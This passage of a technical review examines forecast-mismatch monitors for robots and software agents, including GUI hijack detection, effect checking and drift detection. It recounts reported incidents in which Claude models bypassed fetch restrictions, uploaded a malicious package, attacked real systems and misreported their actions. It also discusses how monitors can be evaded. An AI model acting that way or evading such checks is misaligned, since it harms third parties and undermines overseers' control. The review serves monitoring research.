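| World model's uncertainty | 95.1% | 12.1% |
| How typical the new observation is (logpZO) | 91.3% | 13.2% |
| Forecast error | 87.5% | 11.7% |
| Error in reconstructing the current observation | 45.8% | 19.4% |
| Smoothness of the movement | 25.3% | 35.3% |

Only the forecast error is a form of the mismatch rule, since the model's uncertainty is available before the next observation arrives and isn't compared with it. Yet the uncertainty caught more failures. Ward and colleagues suggest that a forecast in an unfamiliar situation can turn out right by chance, while high uncertainty is a more reliable sign of unfamiliarity. However, the test was very small, with nine failed runs and seven good ones. Results were averaged over 32 ways of choosing the calibration runs, and the gap between 95.1% and 87.5% amounts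 to less than one failed run.

One run also shows why an alarm should stay on until someone clears it. The uncertainty score rose sharply before the robot dropped the cable, then returned to normal once the cable was out of view. A monitor that checked only the current score would have reported no fault while the cable lay on the floor. The score also rose during aborted attempts to grab the cable, which were harmless but rare in the training data. Every method produced more than nine scores per second on a data-centre graphics processor, which is fast enough for this task but about a hundred times slower than De Luca's test rig.

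Ho and colleagues used learned forecasts both to detect problems and to choose a response. Their robot, Boston Dynamics' four-legged Spot, reads gauges with a movable camera. They trained one world model on 14 videos of good readings and another on 14 videos of known failures, such as a partly hidden gauge. They scored how well a video fit each model by the distance between the forecast and actual encodings of the next frame. A video that fits only the first model is classed as a success, one that fits only the second as a known failure, and one that fits neither as an anomaly.

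With each threshold set to accept 90% of the model's own calibration videos, the method correctly classified 91% of 45 successes, 92% of 37 known failures and 91% of 53 anomalies, such as glare or blur. A score based on reconstructing the image correctly classified at most 49% of any class. A simpler score, the Mahalanobis distance of a frame's encoding from the calibration data, identified every anomaly and 90% of each of the other classes. Ho and colleagues distrust that result because they found the score prone to overfitting. Still, in both this study and the one on cables, a score that didn't use forecast error did about as well as one that did, or better.

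Loosening the thresholds did not help. When the thresholds accepted 95% of calibration videos, the share of successes classified correctly fell to 76%, probably because more videos of successes also fitted the failure model. When the thresholds equalled the highest calibration score, the method classified only 9% of successes correctly and none of the failures or anomalies. For the momentum observer, by contrast, a usable threshold can start from the largest normal residual, since a hard collision produces a much larger one.

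On average, the classifications came about 2 to 3.5 seconds before a human observer could see the outcome, but this figure comes from the less accurate 95% setting. On the actual robot, one classification took about three minutes, mainly because the models ran on a remote computer. That delay would make the monitor useless for preventing a collision, but it is tolerable for inspecting a gauge. After a known failure, the robot noted the gauge for a later visit, and after an anomaly caused by a distant, blurry view, it zoomed in and tried again.

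AWARE, the crane study by Beddow and colleagues, addresses a weakness of forecast error that became clear when they replaced motion capture with ordinary cameras. It adds a second signal, the model's running estimate of the crane's hidden properties, such as motor strength. The monitor raises an alarm when either the forecast error or the estimated properties differ too much from those in normal runs. The table gives average precision for the transformer version of AWARE and for its strongest rival, an existing robot world model called RWM.

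| Signal | Motion capture | Cameras only |
|---|---|---|
| AWARE, forecast error alone | 0.87 | 0.46 |
| AWARE, estimated properties alone | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| AWARE, both signals | 0.93 | 0.77 |
| RWM, both signals | 0.90 | 0.61 |

Forecast error was much better at detecting sudden knocks to the load, while the estimated properties were better at detecting a motor that had lost a quarter or half of its speed. The estimates also identified which motor was weakened in 88% of cases with cameras alone and 93% with motion capture. They took about 80 readings, or four seconds, to settle after the fault began, so they would be more useful for guiding repairs than for triggering an emergency stop.

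On the crane, a general-purpose vision-language model missed 21 of the 40 knocks, even though its prompt described the problem it should look for. Beddow and colleagues summarise accuracy across thresholds but do not report a separate false-alarm rate or detection delay, so their results do not show how often a crane with this monitor would stop without cause.

### Warning before the mismatch

A forecast error appears only after something has gone wrong. Two other systems from 2026 are designed to warn earlier by learning what failures look like.

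Qiao, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *MAIA*, trained a world model on normal runs of a robot arm doing tasks that involve contact, such as inserting plugs, wiping surfaces and opening drawers. The model uses the arm's planned actions to forecast camera views and contact forces over the next 50 steps, or 1.7 seconds. A second network checks this predicted future for anomalies, so the monitor can raise an alarm before the robot acts, without waiting to see whether the forecast was right.

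The second network needs labelled examples of anomalies. Qiao and colleagues collected 2,852 runs across 18 tasks, of which 1,817 contained at least one anomaly, and annotators labelled every video frame as normal or anomalous. On tasks from the training set, the system warned of 46% of anomalies before they occurred, with a median lead of 28 steps, or 0.9 seconds. The next best method warned of 35% in advance. Without contact-force data, the system's balanced accuracy fell from 0.765 to 0.665. Balanced accuracy is the average of the shares of anomalous and normal periods classified correctly, and guessing gives 0.5.

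A balanced accuracy of 0.765 is too low for an automatic halt. At that level, a monitor that caught every anomalous period would also flag 47% of normal ones. But a warning before the action can be useful without stopping anything. Qiao and colleagues had the arm's policy propose eight plans at a time and chose the one with the lowest predicted risk. Over 540 attempts with each method, this raised the success rate from 52.6% to 61.5%. The gain was 20 percentage points for wiping and zero for inserting plugs.

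In *FARM*, Pei, Luo and colleagues (2026) needed less detailed labels, only success or failure for each training run. They trained a small network of 33,985 parameters to predict failure from the internal state of an existing world model, which they left unchanged. On seven simulated tasks from the training set, the AUROC was about 0.84. In a related test that used only the first quarter of each run's evaluation period, it was 0.75. The small network takes 0.23 milliseconds per step, not counting the time the world model needs.

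Both systems lost accuracy outside the tasks they had learned. FARM's AUROC fell to about 0.65 on three new simulated tasks, slightly below the 0.67 to 0.68 of a method that needs no failure labels and checks whether the robot's successive plans agree. On a Franka arm, FARM's AUROC was between 0.52 and 0.56, close to guessing, and rose to 0.76 after Pei and colleagues retrained the small network on labelled runs from that arm. Some of their scores on another arm were much higher, up to 0.91 without retraining, but these came from the last recorded frame of each run and so do not measure early warning. MAIA's balanced accuracy on new tasks was 0.615 without extra data and 0.710 after training on ten runs of each task.

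These results support early warning for a robot that repeats known tasks and fails often enough to provide examples. They are less encouraging for failures nobody has seen, the main reason to use the mismatch rule. Detectors trained only on normal runs have not been shown to generalise well either. Qiao and colleagues fitted two such detectors separately to normal runs of each task, but the detectors' balanced accuracies on the new tasks were only 0.50 to 0.51.

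### What carries over to other agents

Fault isolation is probably the most useful idea to borrow. An agent that manages files could have separate forecasts for the number of files changed, the folders affected and the disk space used. If the number matches but the folder does not, the likely problem is a wrong path. A single combined score would show only that something was wrong. Setting thresholds from normal runs also carries over, as CURA has shown for desktop tasks.

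An engineer can write down how an arm's momentum responds to torque, so a large residual has few possible causes, and its size can be read as a torque. No such equation describes how a website will respond to a click, so agents that use software have to rely on learned forecasts. These can be much less reliable. In the cable and gauge studies, roughly one good run in ten received a false alarm or a wrong label.

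Robot arms also benefit from fast sampling. In the collision example, the monitor took about 25 readings before it raised the alarm, while the arm moved 1.2 cm. A software agent with a limit of 100 steps would use a quarter of its run in 25 observations. An arm's speed also limits the damage it can do between readings, since at 50 cm per second it moves half a millimetre in a millisecond, whereas a software agent can delete 12,000 files with a single command before it receives its next observation.

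Most robot arms can brake and hold their position, which is usually safe, though it sometimes traps a person. Many agents have no similarly safe way to stop. A quadcopter like the one hit with a broomstick would fall if its motors stopped, and a program halted halfway through moving a database may leave both copies unusable. The robot studies provide little evidence about halting such agents, because people steered the robots in the cable and crane runs and the gauge recordings, and none of the three studies measured whether an automatic halt prevented harm.

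## Agents that use software: predicting screens and tool results

Developers have built world models that forecast the next web page, screenshot or tool reply an agent will receive. The forecast may be text, an image, code that draws the expected screen, or a list of numbers that encodes it. In each case, the monitor has to determine whether a difference between the forecast and the real observation matters.

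### Many acceptable replies

Suppose an agent orders a book and its world model forecasts a confirmation page. The real page contains an unpredictable order number, a delivery date and an advertisement, so a monitor that compared the two pages character by character would report a mismatch after every successful order. Short replies cause the same problem, since "12 removed", "Deleted 12 files" and no reply can each mean that a deletion worked.

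Even simple environments contain details that no forecast could get right. In ALFWorld, a text game set in a simulated home, an agent that walks to a side table receives a list of the objects on it. A world model with no information about the table can forecast that the agent will arrive, but not that the list will include a mug and a tomato.

A designer can limit the forecast to what the action should determine, such as one order for the right book at the right price. This makes the check precise, but someone has to choose the relevant fields for each kind of action. A general-purpose agent takes too many kinds of action for this to be practical for all of them.

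Forecasts of tool output are often wrong even when differences in wording don't count as errors. *MLE-World* (Ko, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter language model on about 500,000 recorded runs of machine-learning programs. The model reads a program and a description of its data, then forecasts the terminal output, which may include an error message, a training log and a score. A second language model judged whether the forecast agreed with the real output, because exact matching would have marked rewordings as wrong.

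In a test of the forecast's format, agreement was 59.4% when the model predicted only the terminal output. It rose to 62.8% when the model also predicted the type of error and the score as separate fields. The final model reached 77.9% on new programs for tasks it had trained on, and 53.3% on three unfamiliar tasks. The table shows what would happen if every disagreement stopped the agent, assuming that the outcomes of different programs are independent:

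| Forecaster | Agreement | Programs that cause a halt | Ten-program runs that finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal output only | 59.4% | 41% | 0.5% |
| With separate fields | 62.8% | 37% | 1% |
| Final model, familiar tasks | 77.9% | 22% | 8% |
| Final model, unfamiliar tasks | 53.3% | 47% | 0.2% |

Few of these halts would prevent any harm, because unexpected crashes are a normal part of programming. More than half of the programs in the training data crashed, and an agent that writes such programs normally reads the error message and repairs the code.

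A monitor could instead halt the agent only when a confident forecast fails. Each MLE-World forecast begins with a predicted outcome, either a type of error or a clean run, and the probability the model gives that outcome serves as its confidence. Agreement with the real output rose steadily with this confidence. The model predicted every syntax error in the test, because these are visible in the code, but did worst on programs that ran out of time. Ko and colleagues used the confidence to decide which programs an agent could skip running, and did not test it as a trigger for halts.

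### Comparing meaning instead of wording

A language model can compare the meaning of a forecast with that of the actual reply, but it may be an unreliable judge. *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026) describes a method that trains agents to predict the next observation and rewards them for accurate predictions. The experimenters tried two sources of reward, a language model with 235 billion parameters acting as a judge and the distance between text embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning.

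The table shows how often the trained agents then completed tasks in ALFWorld and in τ²-Bench, a simulation of customer service:

| Source of reward | ALFWorld | τ²-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 13.0% | 31.9% |
| Judge, yes-or-no verdict | 14.5% | 31.3% |
| Judge, graded verdict | 3.6% | 33.7% |
| Embedding distance | 32.6% | 38.8% |

Training with the judge helped little or not at all, and the graded verdict made the ALFWorld agent much worse. The paper reports that the judge sometimes rewarded "hacked" responses, meaning inaccurate forecasts that earned a good verdict.

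This evidence concerns a judge that a model was being trained to satisfy. Ko and colleagues' judge agreed with human labels in 96.7% of cases, but no model had been trained to satisfy it. A language model may therefore be adequate for comparing forecasts with replies, as long as nobody trains the agent or the forecaster to avoid halts. With such training, the agent may learn to satisfy the judge without becoming any safer.

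Embedding distance takes less compute and did better in this experiment, but it can miss differences in quantity. The sentences "12 files removed" and "12,000 files removed" are about the same subject and share most of their words, so their embeddings may be close together. A designer who cares about quantities should compare the numbers directly.

### Forecasting an encoded screen

A monitor can avoid both the judge and the wording problem if its world model forecasts the encoding of the next screen. *Right Screen, Wrong Transition* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces such a model, the Latent GUI (graphical user interface) World Model, or LGWM.

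LGWM divides a screenshot into 512 patches and describes each one with 768 numbers. It also encodes the agent's action, including the type of action, any text, and the position of a touch. The touch and the patches share one coordinate system, which helps the model relate a tap to the button beneath it. A predictor combines this information into a forecast of all 512 patches on the next screen. After the action, the same encoder processes the real screen, and the surprise score is

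```
score = 1 − cos(ẑ, z),   where cos(ẑ, z) = (ẑ · z) / (|ẑ| × |z|)
```

Here ẑ is the forecast encoding and z is the actual encoding. The cosine measures how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction. For a forecast of (3, 4) and an actual encoding of (4, 3), the cosine is 24/25, so the score is 0.04. If the actual encoding is (4, −3), the cosine is 0 and the score is 1.

Zhang and colleagues trained LGWM on 1.85 million recorded transitions from phones and web pages, without labelling any as safe or unsafe. Most of a screen usually stays the same after a tap, so a model could do fairly well by copying the current screen. To discourage this, they gave changed patches eight times as much weight as unchanged ones. They also added a training term to keep the encodings varied, because otherwise the model might encode all screens almost identically, which would make every score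 close to zero and hide failed forecasts.

The forecasts had an average cosine similarity of 0.618 with the true next screen and 0.245 with the current one, so the model was not just copying the current screen. An ordinary step therefore has an error (1 − cosine similarity) of about 0.38, and a practical stopping threshold has to be well above that.

Unlike CURA's screen predictor, LGWM uses the agent's action to make its forecast. Zhang and colleagues tested this by making one forecast from the real action and another from a different action, then checking which was closer to the true next screen. The forecast from the real action was closer 89% of the time when the replacement was a different type of action, and 80% when it was a tap on a different target. The score would therefore not reliably show whether a tap had hit the wrong button.

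### The same login screen after two different taps

A login screen is normal after a tap on "Sign in", but after a tap on "View order" it may be an attempt to steal a password. RSWT-Bench, the test that Zhang and colleagues built for LGWM, contains 222 pairs of legitimate and hijacked cases, and both cases in a pair use the same screen asking for login details. In the legitimate case, the screen follows the action that led to it in a recording. For the hijacked case, the researchers took a starting screen and an action from an unrelated recording and replaced the true result with the login screen.

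A detector that looks only at the final screen cannot do better than chance on this test, because the legitimate and hijacked groups contain exactly the same 222 final screens. The detector gives each screen the same score in both groups, so every pair it ranks correctly is offset by a pair it ranks incorrectly, and a screen compared with itself is a tie.

The results use AUC, the same measure as CURA's AUROC. Here it is the probability that a hijacked transition scores higher than a legitimate one, with a tie counting as half. A detector that sees only the final screen therefore has an AUC of exactly 0.5.

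LGWM's surprise score reached an AUC of 0.987 and took 17 milliseconds per decision. Within the pairs, it gave the hijacked case the higher score 219 times out of 222. The table compares it with general vision-language models, which received both screens and the action, and with world models that generate a readable or visible forecast:

| Method | Type | AUC | Time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
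| Gemini 3.7 Flash | Closed general model | 0.995 | – |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Closed general model | 0.988 | – |
| LGWM | Encoded forecast | 0.987 | 0.017 s |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | Closed general model | 0.973 | – |
| Human annotators (40 examples) | – | 0.958 | – |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | Open general model | 0.909 | 3.7 s |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Open general model | 0.907 | 1.1 s |
| gWorld-8B | Generated forecast | 0.885 | 113 s |
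| SAWM | Generated forecast | 0.882 | 1.1 s |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Closed general model | 0.880 | – |
| Code2World | Generated forecast | 0.870 | 93 s |
| MobileWorld-HTML | Generated forecast | 0.577 | 124 s |

The differences between LGWM and the three best general models were not statistically significant, so a separate world model is not essential for catching these hijacks. LGWM's main advantage is that it is fast enough to check every step. Gemini 3.7 Flash, which was also the judge for the generated forecasts, did better when it judged the transition directly than when it compared the real screen with a generated one. This suggests that poor forecasts misled it.

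LGWM's forecast adds information. A classifier that Zhang and colleagues trained on both screens and the action, but without the forecast, reached only 0.833. Another classifier, given only the screen before the action, still reached 0.796, so the benchmark contains some clues unrelated to the transition. For example, a page with a "Sign in" button is more likely to lead to a legitimate login.

The simulated hijacks may also be easier to detect than real ones. A login screen from an unrelated recording may belong to an app with different colours and layout, whereas a real attacker could copy the look of the app in use. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they have not measured how hard it would be for an attacker to evade the detector by producing a screen that matches the forecast.

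A high AUC also does not guarantee a useful alarm. For 100-step runs, the tolerable false-alarm rate is about 0.05% per step. If the scores for legitimate and hijacked transitions followed bell curves of equal width, a detector with an AUC of 0.987 would catch only about 45% of hijacks at that false-alarm rate. The real scores may follow other distributions, so a designer would have to measure detection at the chosen threshold.

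### Harmful and harmless surprises

LGWM's surprise score does little to distinguish harmful mismatches from harmless ones. Zhang and colleagues compared the hijacked transitions with harmless mismatches, which they made in the same way but with innocuous replacement screens. The score separated the two groups with an AUC of 0.513, barely better than guessing. A monitor that used this score alone would be about as likely to stop the agent for an unexpected settings page as for a hijacked login screen.

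The direction of the error was much more informative. Suppose an encoding had two numbers, one that rises when a screen asks for a password and one that rises when it shows an advertisement. The forecast is (2, 2). A login screen produces (5, 2) and an advertisement produces (2, 5). Both have a cosine of 0.92 with the forecast, and so a surprise score of 0.08. But the errors, (3, 0) and (0, 3), point in different directions. Subtracting the second number in each error from the first gives 3 for the login screen and −3 for the advertisement.

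LGWM's encodings have no such labels, so Zhang and colleagues trained a readout to find the direction of error that indicates harm. The readout multiplies each component of the error and the encoded action by a learned weight, adds the results, and converts the total into a probability of harm. It separated harmful from harmless mismatches with an AUC of 0.953. The general models scored between 0.512 and 0.614, but they were asked whether the transition was consistent, not whether it was harmful.

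Part of the readout's success may come from recognising login screens, since all the harmful mismatches ended on a login screen and none of the harmless ones did. This does not explain all of its success, because the same readout reached 0.930 on the 222 pairs, where the final screen gives no help.

The readout also needs labelled examples of harm, which the mismatch rule was meant to avoid. Zhang and colleagues trained it on a separate set of 6,786 examples, and the harm in their test was always an unexpected request for login details. These results give no evidence that it would recognise a mass deletion or a payment to the wrong account. A designer could use it to dismiss familiar, harmless surprises such as pop-ups, but still halt the agent after any large surprise that comes before an action it cannot undo.

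### Checking changes before they become permanent

The surprise score arrives after the action has taken effect, which is too late to prevent the deletion of the 12,000 files. Some software can make changes provisionally, which allows an earlier comparison. *Beyond Approved Actions* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes EffectMatch, which uses this ability to compare an action's actual changes with an approved list before making them permanent.

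Suppose an agent has to mark invoice 4711 as paid. Before it acts, the application that assigned the task approves only one change, from "pending" to "paid". EffectMatch runs the agent's command inside a database transaction, which keeps the changes provisional. The invoice changes as intended, but an automatic database rule also creates a notification. Although the command reports success, EffectMatch finds two changes instead of the one approved, so it cancels both and blocks any later task that depends on the payment.

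The comparison has three possible outcomes:

- "Exact" means that EffectMatch has a complete record of the changes and they match the approval.
- "Diverged" means that the record is complete but the changes differ from the approval.
- "Indeterminate" means that EffectMatch cannot establish whether the record is complete.

Dependent work continues only if the observation exactly matches the forecast. This is stricter than the mismatch rule, because missing evidence might produce no surprise under that rule.

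Exact comparison works here because a database records changes in a fixed format and the approval specifies which ones count. Some differences are still harmless, so in one test with live agents, the comparison had to ignore the order of items in a shopping cart and allow new items to have different identification numbers.

On three database tasks, EffectMatch completed all 9 normal runs and rejected all 27 runs in which the experimenters had introduced an extra write, a missing row or an altered value. A rule that checked the text of each command could not detect these faults because the text had not changed. On 12 tasks from shopping, customer support and travel, EffectMatch completed all 36 normal runs and rejected all 117 runs with incorrect results.

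EffectMatch also avoided some false alarms by checking results instead of calls. Of the 36 runs in which agents were made to repeat calls, 27 still ended in the approved state, and EffectMatch accepted all 27. An alternative method, which cancelled the changes whenever a tool reported an error, blocked 12 of those 27 and accepted all nine runs in which the repetition had done damage.

These near-perfect results depend on knowing the right answer in advance. For the 15 tasks above, the experimenters worked out the approved changes from the request, the initial data and the business rules. In a larger test on 206 tasks, they used the saved results of correct runs. EffectMatch therefore enforces a specification, and its results do not show that a world model could forecast the right changes. The approval also has to come from outside the agent, because an agent that misunderstood its task would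 approve the wrong changes.

In the file-deletion example, the user or application could approve a list of 12 files and run the command on a private copy of the folder. The comparison would find 12,000 deletions, and the copy would be discarded, leaving the original files intact. But many external services don't let an agent try an action before it takes effect. After an agent sends an email through one of these services, EffectMatch can record a mismatch and block later steps, but it can't unsend the email.

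### Whether agents stop unprompted

An external halt would be less necessary if agents reliably stopped when something went wrong. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 263 pairs of tasks. The agent should complete one task in each pair, while the other differs in a single detail that gives it a reason to refuse or ask for clarification. An agent passes only if it handles both correctly, so one that always acts or always refuses scores zero.

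Among 17 models available by May 2026, the best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 59.5% of the pairs. On average, the models completed 80.6% of the tasks they should have completed and stopped on 59.1% of those they should not have completed. Models that did better on one version of the tasks did not tend to do better on the other. Within a pair, a given model was slightly less likely to stop when it should if it completed the other version.

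Some reasons to stop appear only while the agent is working, such as a failed tool, conflicting evidence or a newly discovered risk. In 74% of the failures involving such reasons, the agent had already received the reason to stop in a tool result and continued anyway. One model read out a label marking a document as confidential and then produced the protected content. Seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. In 2.6% of all runs in which the agent should have held back, it acted and then claimed that it had not.

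A mismatch rule could help with some of these failures. In one task, a file gives its version as 2024 while an official register gives 2025. If the world model had forecast that the register would confirm 2024, the rule would have stopped the agent before it wrote a report on the wrong version. Liu and colleagues did not test such a rule, and it would not stop the agent when the world model had correctly forecast the problem.

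Agents may also ignore a forecast given as advice. Wang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Black-Box Large Language Model Agents with Pitfall Anticipation World Model*, gave forecasts to Claude Sonnet 4.5 before it acted and let it reconsider. Forecasts of the next observation raised its success rate from 54.6% to 58.5% on simulated science tasks, and from 72.7% to 73.1% on web tasks. When the agent received only forecasts that warned of failure or lack of progress, it changed its action in response to 37% of them on science tasks and 46% on web tasks. Some warnings were probably wrong, so ignoring them was not always a mistake, but warning an agent clearly does not have the same effect as halting it.

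Similar behaviour has occurred on real websites. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of incident involving its model Claude:

- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website
- working around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee
- using link-shortening services to get around the limits of its tool for fetching web pages

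Anthropic judged that the cases had minimal real-world impact. According to PyTorchKR's Korean summary of the report (2026), most were what Anthropic calls persistence, in which Claude could not finish a task as given and worked around the restriction instead of stopping. The tasks were ordinary, such as searching the web or collecting data, and Anthropic thinks clearer instructions might have prevented some of the incidents. Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that the company has since cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

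When an agent tries to work around a refusal, the mismatch rule is most likely to catch it at the first refusal. If the agent expects a page and its tool refuses to fetch it, the forecast fails and the rule can stop the agent before it looks for another route. If the monitor waits, the agent may try a shortened link and receive the page it expected, so the forecast doesn't fail again. But websites refuse requests for many harmless reasons, so stopping the agent at every refusal would cause many false alarms. A designer could stop the agent only when the refusal concerns permission, and let it retry when a server is busy.

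Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a more serious group of four incidents, in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real systems during security exercises. The models' instructions wrongly described a simulation without internet access, when a configuration error had connected them to the open internet. In some cases, the models tried to stop the task. But when Anthropic edited one transcript to make it clearer that the systems were real, Claude Mythos 5 continued its attack while acknowledging a greater chance of real harm. The company considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody instructs the model to carry out an attack.

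The instructions in these exercises implied a forecast that no computer outside the simulation would reply. A monitor with a list of the simulation's addresses could have halted the agent at the first reply from any other address. Without the list, the monitor might have mistaken a real website for part of the exercise.

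## Failures that cause no surprise

An agent can do serious harm while all its forecasts come true. It may expect the harm and go ahead anyway, its plan and its forecast may rest on the same mistake, or it may never observe the harm. In other cases the forecast does fail, but too gradually to raise an alarm, or the harm happens before the monitor has enough evidence to stop the agent.

### Harm the agent expects

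The mismatch rule tests an agent's predictions, not its goals. Anthropic has published case studies in which AI agents worked against their users' instructions, for example by altering records or hiding a code change. An agent that sets out to alter a record will forecast the altered record, so its surprise score stays low. Improving the world model doesn't help, because the agent then predicts the harmful result more accurately.

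Claude Mythos 5's attack during a misconfigured security exercise is a more serious example. According to Anthropic, the model put a malicious package on PyPI, the public site that supplies most Python software. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database. Some earlier steps had failed, including an attempt to pay for a phone number, and a monitor might have stopped the agent at one of them. But the upload worked as planned, so its result would have matched an accurate forecast.

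The model repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, which makes it hard to establish what it expected. Anthropic found several points where the model responded to signs of the real internet by noting that its next step would work whether the internet was real or simulated. When Anthropic edited the evidence and reran the model, it stopped only if those signs were unambiguous.

### A false belief behind both plan and forecast

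In another of these exercises, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company because the company had the same name as the fictional target. The model recognised that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise because the exercise network could reach it. It then downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. The model was wrong about whether it had permission, and a server's replies contain no information about that. A forecast that the server would return user data would have been correct.

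An internal research model spent a long time testing whether its internet connection was real, then wrongly concluded that it was using a replica of the entire internet. Observation could hardly correct this mistake. A perfect replica would return the same pages as the real internet, so the false belief would not cause any forecast to fail. The model eventually realised its mistake and stopped, but in most of Anthropic's reruns it kept attacking.

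A separate forecaster helps with such mistakes only if it doesn't adopt the agent's belief. When Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 individual tool results from the PyPI incident, without the preceding context, they were much more likely than the original to recognise a real system. But a monitor that read the original's reasoning accepted its claim that the environment was simulated, and would have missed the incident. Designers should therefore consider giving the forecaster the agent's actions and observations but not its explanation of them.

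### Harm the agent cannot observe

In June 1995, the cruise ship Royal Majesty ran aground near Nantucket with 1,509 people on board, although its autopilot made much the same comparison as the mismatch rule. According to *Safety Recommendation* (1995) from the NTSB, the US transport accident investigator, the autopilot forecast the ship's position from its speed and heading (dead reckoning) and compared it with the position from the satellite navigation (GPS) unit. A difference of more than 200 metres would have set off a loud alarm.

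The GPS antenna's cable had come loose, so the GPS unit had also switched to dead reckoning. It used the same speed and heading data as the autopilot, so the two positions were almost identical. Neither calculation allowed for wind or current, which carried the ship more than 17 miles off course. The alarm did not sound because the autopilot was comparing one forecast with another.

Other instruments on the bridge could have revealed the error. The Loran-C radio navigation unit showed the correct position, but the autopilot could use only one source at a time. The depth alarm could have detected the shallow water, but investigators found it set to zero, the setting the crew used in port to stop it sounding constantly. The GPS unit also marked its data as invalid, but the autopilot's software did not check for the mark.

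The ship's owner later installed a GPS unit that sends no position when it loses the satellites, which should set off the autopilot's alarm immediately. A software agent's monitor should similarly treat a missing or outdated observation as a fault. If a tool returns a saved copy of a page when the network fails, the agent may receive exactly what it forecast, even if the page has since changed.

### Changes too slow to raise an alarm

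Hong (2026), in *The Boiling Frog Threshold*, tested how fast a sensor must drift for a monitor to detect it. The experiments used four simulated robots: the one-legged Hopper, the two-legged HalfCheetah and Walker2d, and the four-legged Ant. Each robot had a trained policy and a separate world model that forecast the next state from the current state and action. The surprise score was the squared forecast error.

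Each run lasted up to 1,000 steps. The first 300 were normal and provided the baseline for the detectors. Hong then added an offset to the robot's velocity readings. The offset grew by ε, the drift intensity, at each step, so it reached 700ε by the end of a full run. Hong tested 16 intensities from 0.0001 to 0.5, with 80 runs for each condition.

Three families of detector monitored the score:

- The Doubt Index smooths the error and raises an alarm when it stays a set number of standard deviations above the baseline for long enough.
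- The variance detector raises an alarm when the error fluctuates much more over 50 steps than it did in the baseline.
- The percentile detector looks for errors above the 95th or 99th percentile of the baseline, without smoothing.

For every robot and detector family, the detection rate rose from about 0% to about 100% over a narrow range of intensities. The table gives the thresholds for different settings of the Doubt Index. The last column gives each threshold multiplied by 700, which would be the offset at the end of a full run.

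| Robot | Average error without drift | Detection threshold, ε | Final offset at the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 0.163 | 0.0003–0.004 | 0.21–2.8 |
| Hopper | 0.002 | 0.007–0.012 | 4.9–8.4 |
| Walker2d | 0.095 | 0.0003–0.003 | 0.21–2.1 |
| Ant | 0.025 | 0.0001–0.001 | 0.07–0.7 |

An accurate forecaster did not guarantee sensitive detection. Hopper had the smallest normal error but the highest threshold. For HalfCheetah, a larger world model reduced the normal error from 0.254 to 0.145 but left the threshold almost unchanged. Hong attributes this to the detector measuring errors relative to their normal spread, which also shrinks. That explanation holds only if the extra error caused by the drift shrinks in proportion. The forecaster's accuracy alone does not predict how the detector will respond to drift, so a designer has to inject drift and measure the response.

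The sharp threshold may be partly due to the length of the runs. A steady drift keeps growing, so one at half the threshold intensity would reach the same final offset after 1,400 steps instead of 700. A detector with a fixed baseline would probably detect it then, but until that point the agent would act on increasingly wrong readings. A monitor that keeps updating its baseline may never detect the drift, and an attacker can exploit this weakness.

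False alarms make some of the thresholds hard to interpret. On Walker2d, the detectors raised alarms in 12% to 44% of runs with almost no drift. After correcting for this, Hong put Walker2d's threshold at about 0.002 for every setting. Ant's lowest threshold, 0.0001, may not indicate real sensitivity, because Hong treats that intensity as almost no drift when measuring false alarms.

CUSUM did even worse, raising false alarms in more than 95% of runs without drift. Hong concludes that CUSUM is fundamentally unsuited to forecast errors because their normal level changes during a run. But calibration on whole runs can allow for such changes, and it usually kept CURA's CUSUM within its false-alarm limit.

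### Can a monitor detect periodic drift?

Hong also tested an oscillating offset, ε × sin(2π × 0.01 × t), which completes a cycle every 100 steps. No detector flagged it on any robot, even at the highest intensity. Hong calls this a fundamental limit of monitoring by forecast error, because the positive and negative offsets cancel out.

The comparison between periodic and steady drift is unequal because the intensity ε means something different in each case. At an intensity of 0.01, a steady drift reaches an offset of 7 by the end of the run, while a periodic drift never exceeds 0.01. Hong reports that steady drift raised the power of HalfCheetah's error signal to about 200 times its normal level, while periodic drift left it at 0.8 times that level. Because one offset is 700 times as large as the other, these results provide little evidence about whether periodic drift is especially hard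 to detect.

The strongest periodic drift peaked at 0.5, which was smaller than the final offset at the strictest threshold for every robot. Size is a weaker explanation for the missed drift at more sensitive settings. HalfCheetah's lowest threshold corresponds to a final offset of only 0.21, so if the periodic test included that setting, something besides the drift's size must have prevented its detection.

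Cancellation is not a convincing explanation, because the score is a squared error. Offsets of +0.5 and −0.5 both have a square of 0.25. If the normal error is r and an unrelated periodic offset d is added to it, the average score is

```
average of (r + d)² = average of r² + ε²/2
```

The positive and negative parts of the drift cancel only in the term 2rd, so the d² term still raises the average error. At ε = 0.01 it would add 0.00005, which is negligible next to HalfCheetah's normal error of 0.163. At ε = 0.5 it would add 0.125, raising the average error by about three quarters. The percentile detector checks individual errors, so cancellation over a cycle couldn't hide the drift from it either.

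More likely, the drift goes undetected because the forecast starts from the corrupted reading. If a velocity sensor reads 0.5 too high now and almost 0.5 too high at the next step, the forecaster may carry the offset forward and predict the next reading correctly. The strongest periodic drift changed by at most 0.03 per step, so it would cause little forecast error. A steady drift could go undetected in the same way until the offset grew so large that the readings no longer resembled the forecaster's training data.

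A monitor on the Airbus A380 avoids this problem by predicting the position of each control surface from the command sent to it, using a model of the hydraulic actuator. A faulty sensor therefore can't pass its oscillation on to the forecast. The monitor keeps the sign of the forecast error and counts how often the error crosses a threshold in alternate directions, so the oscillation itself triggers the alarm. Ossmann, Weiser and colleagues have since designed residual filters to detect oscillating failures in flight controls.

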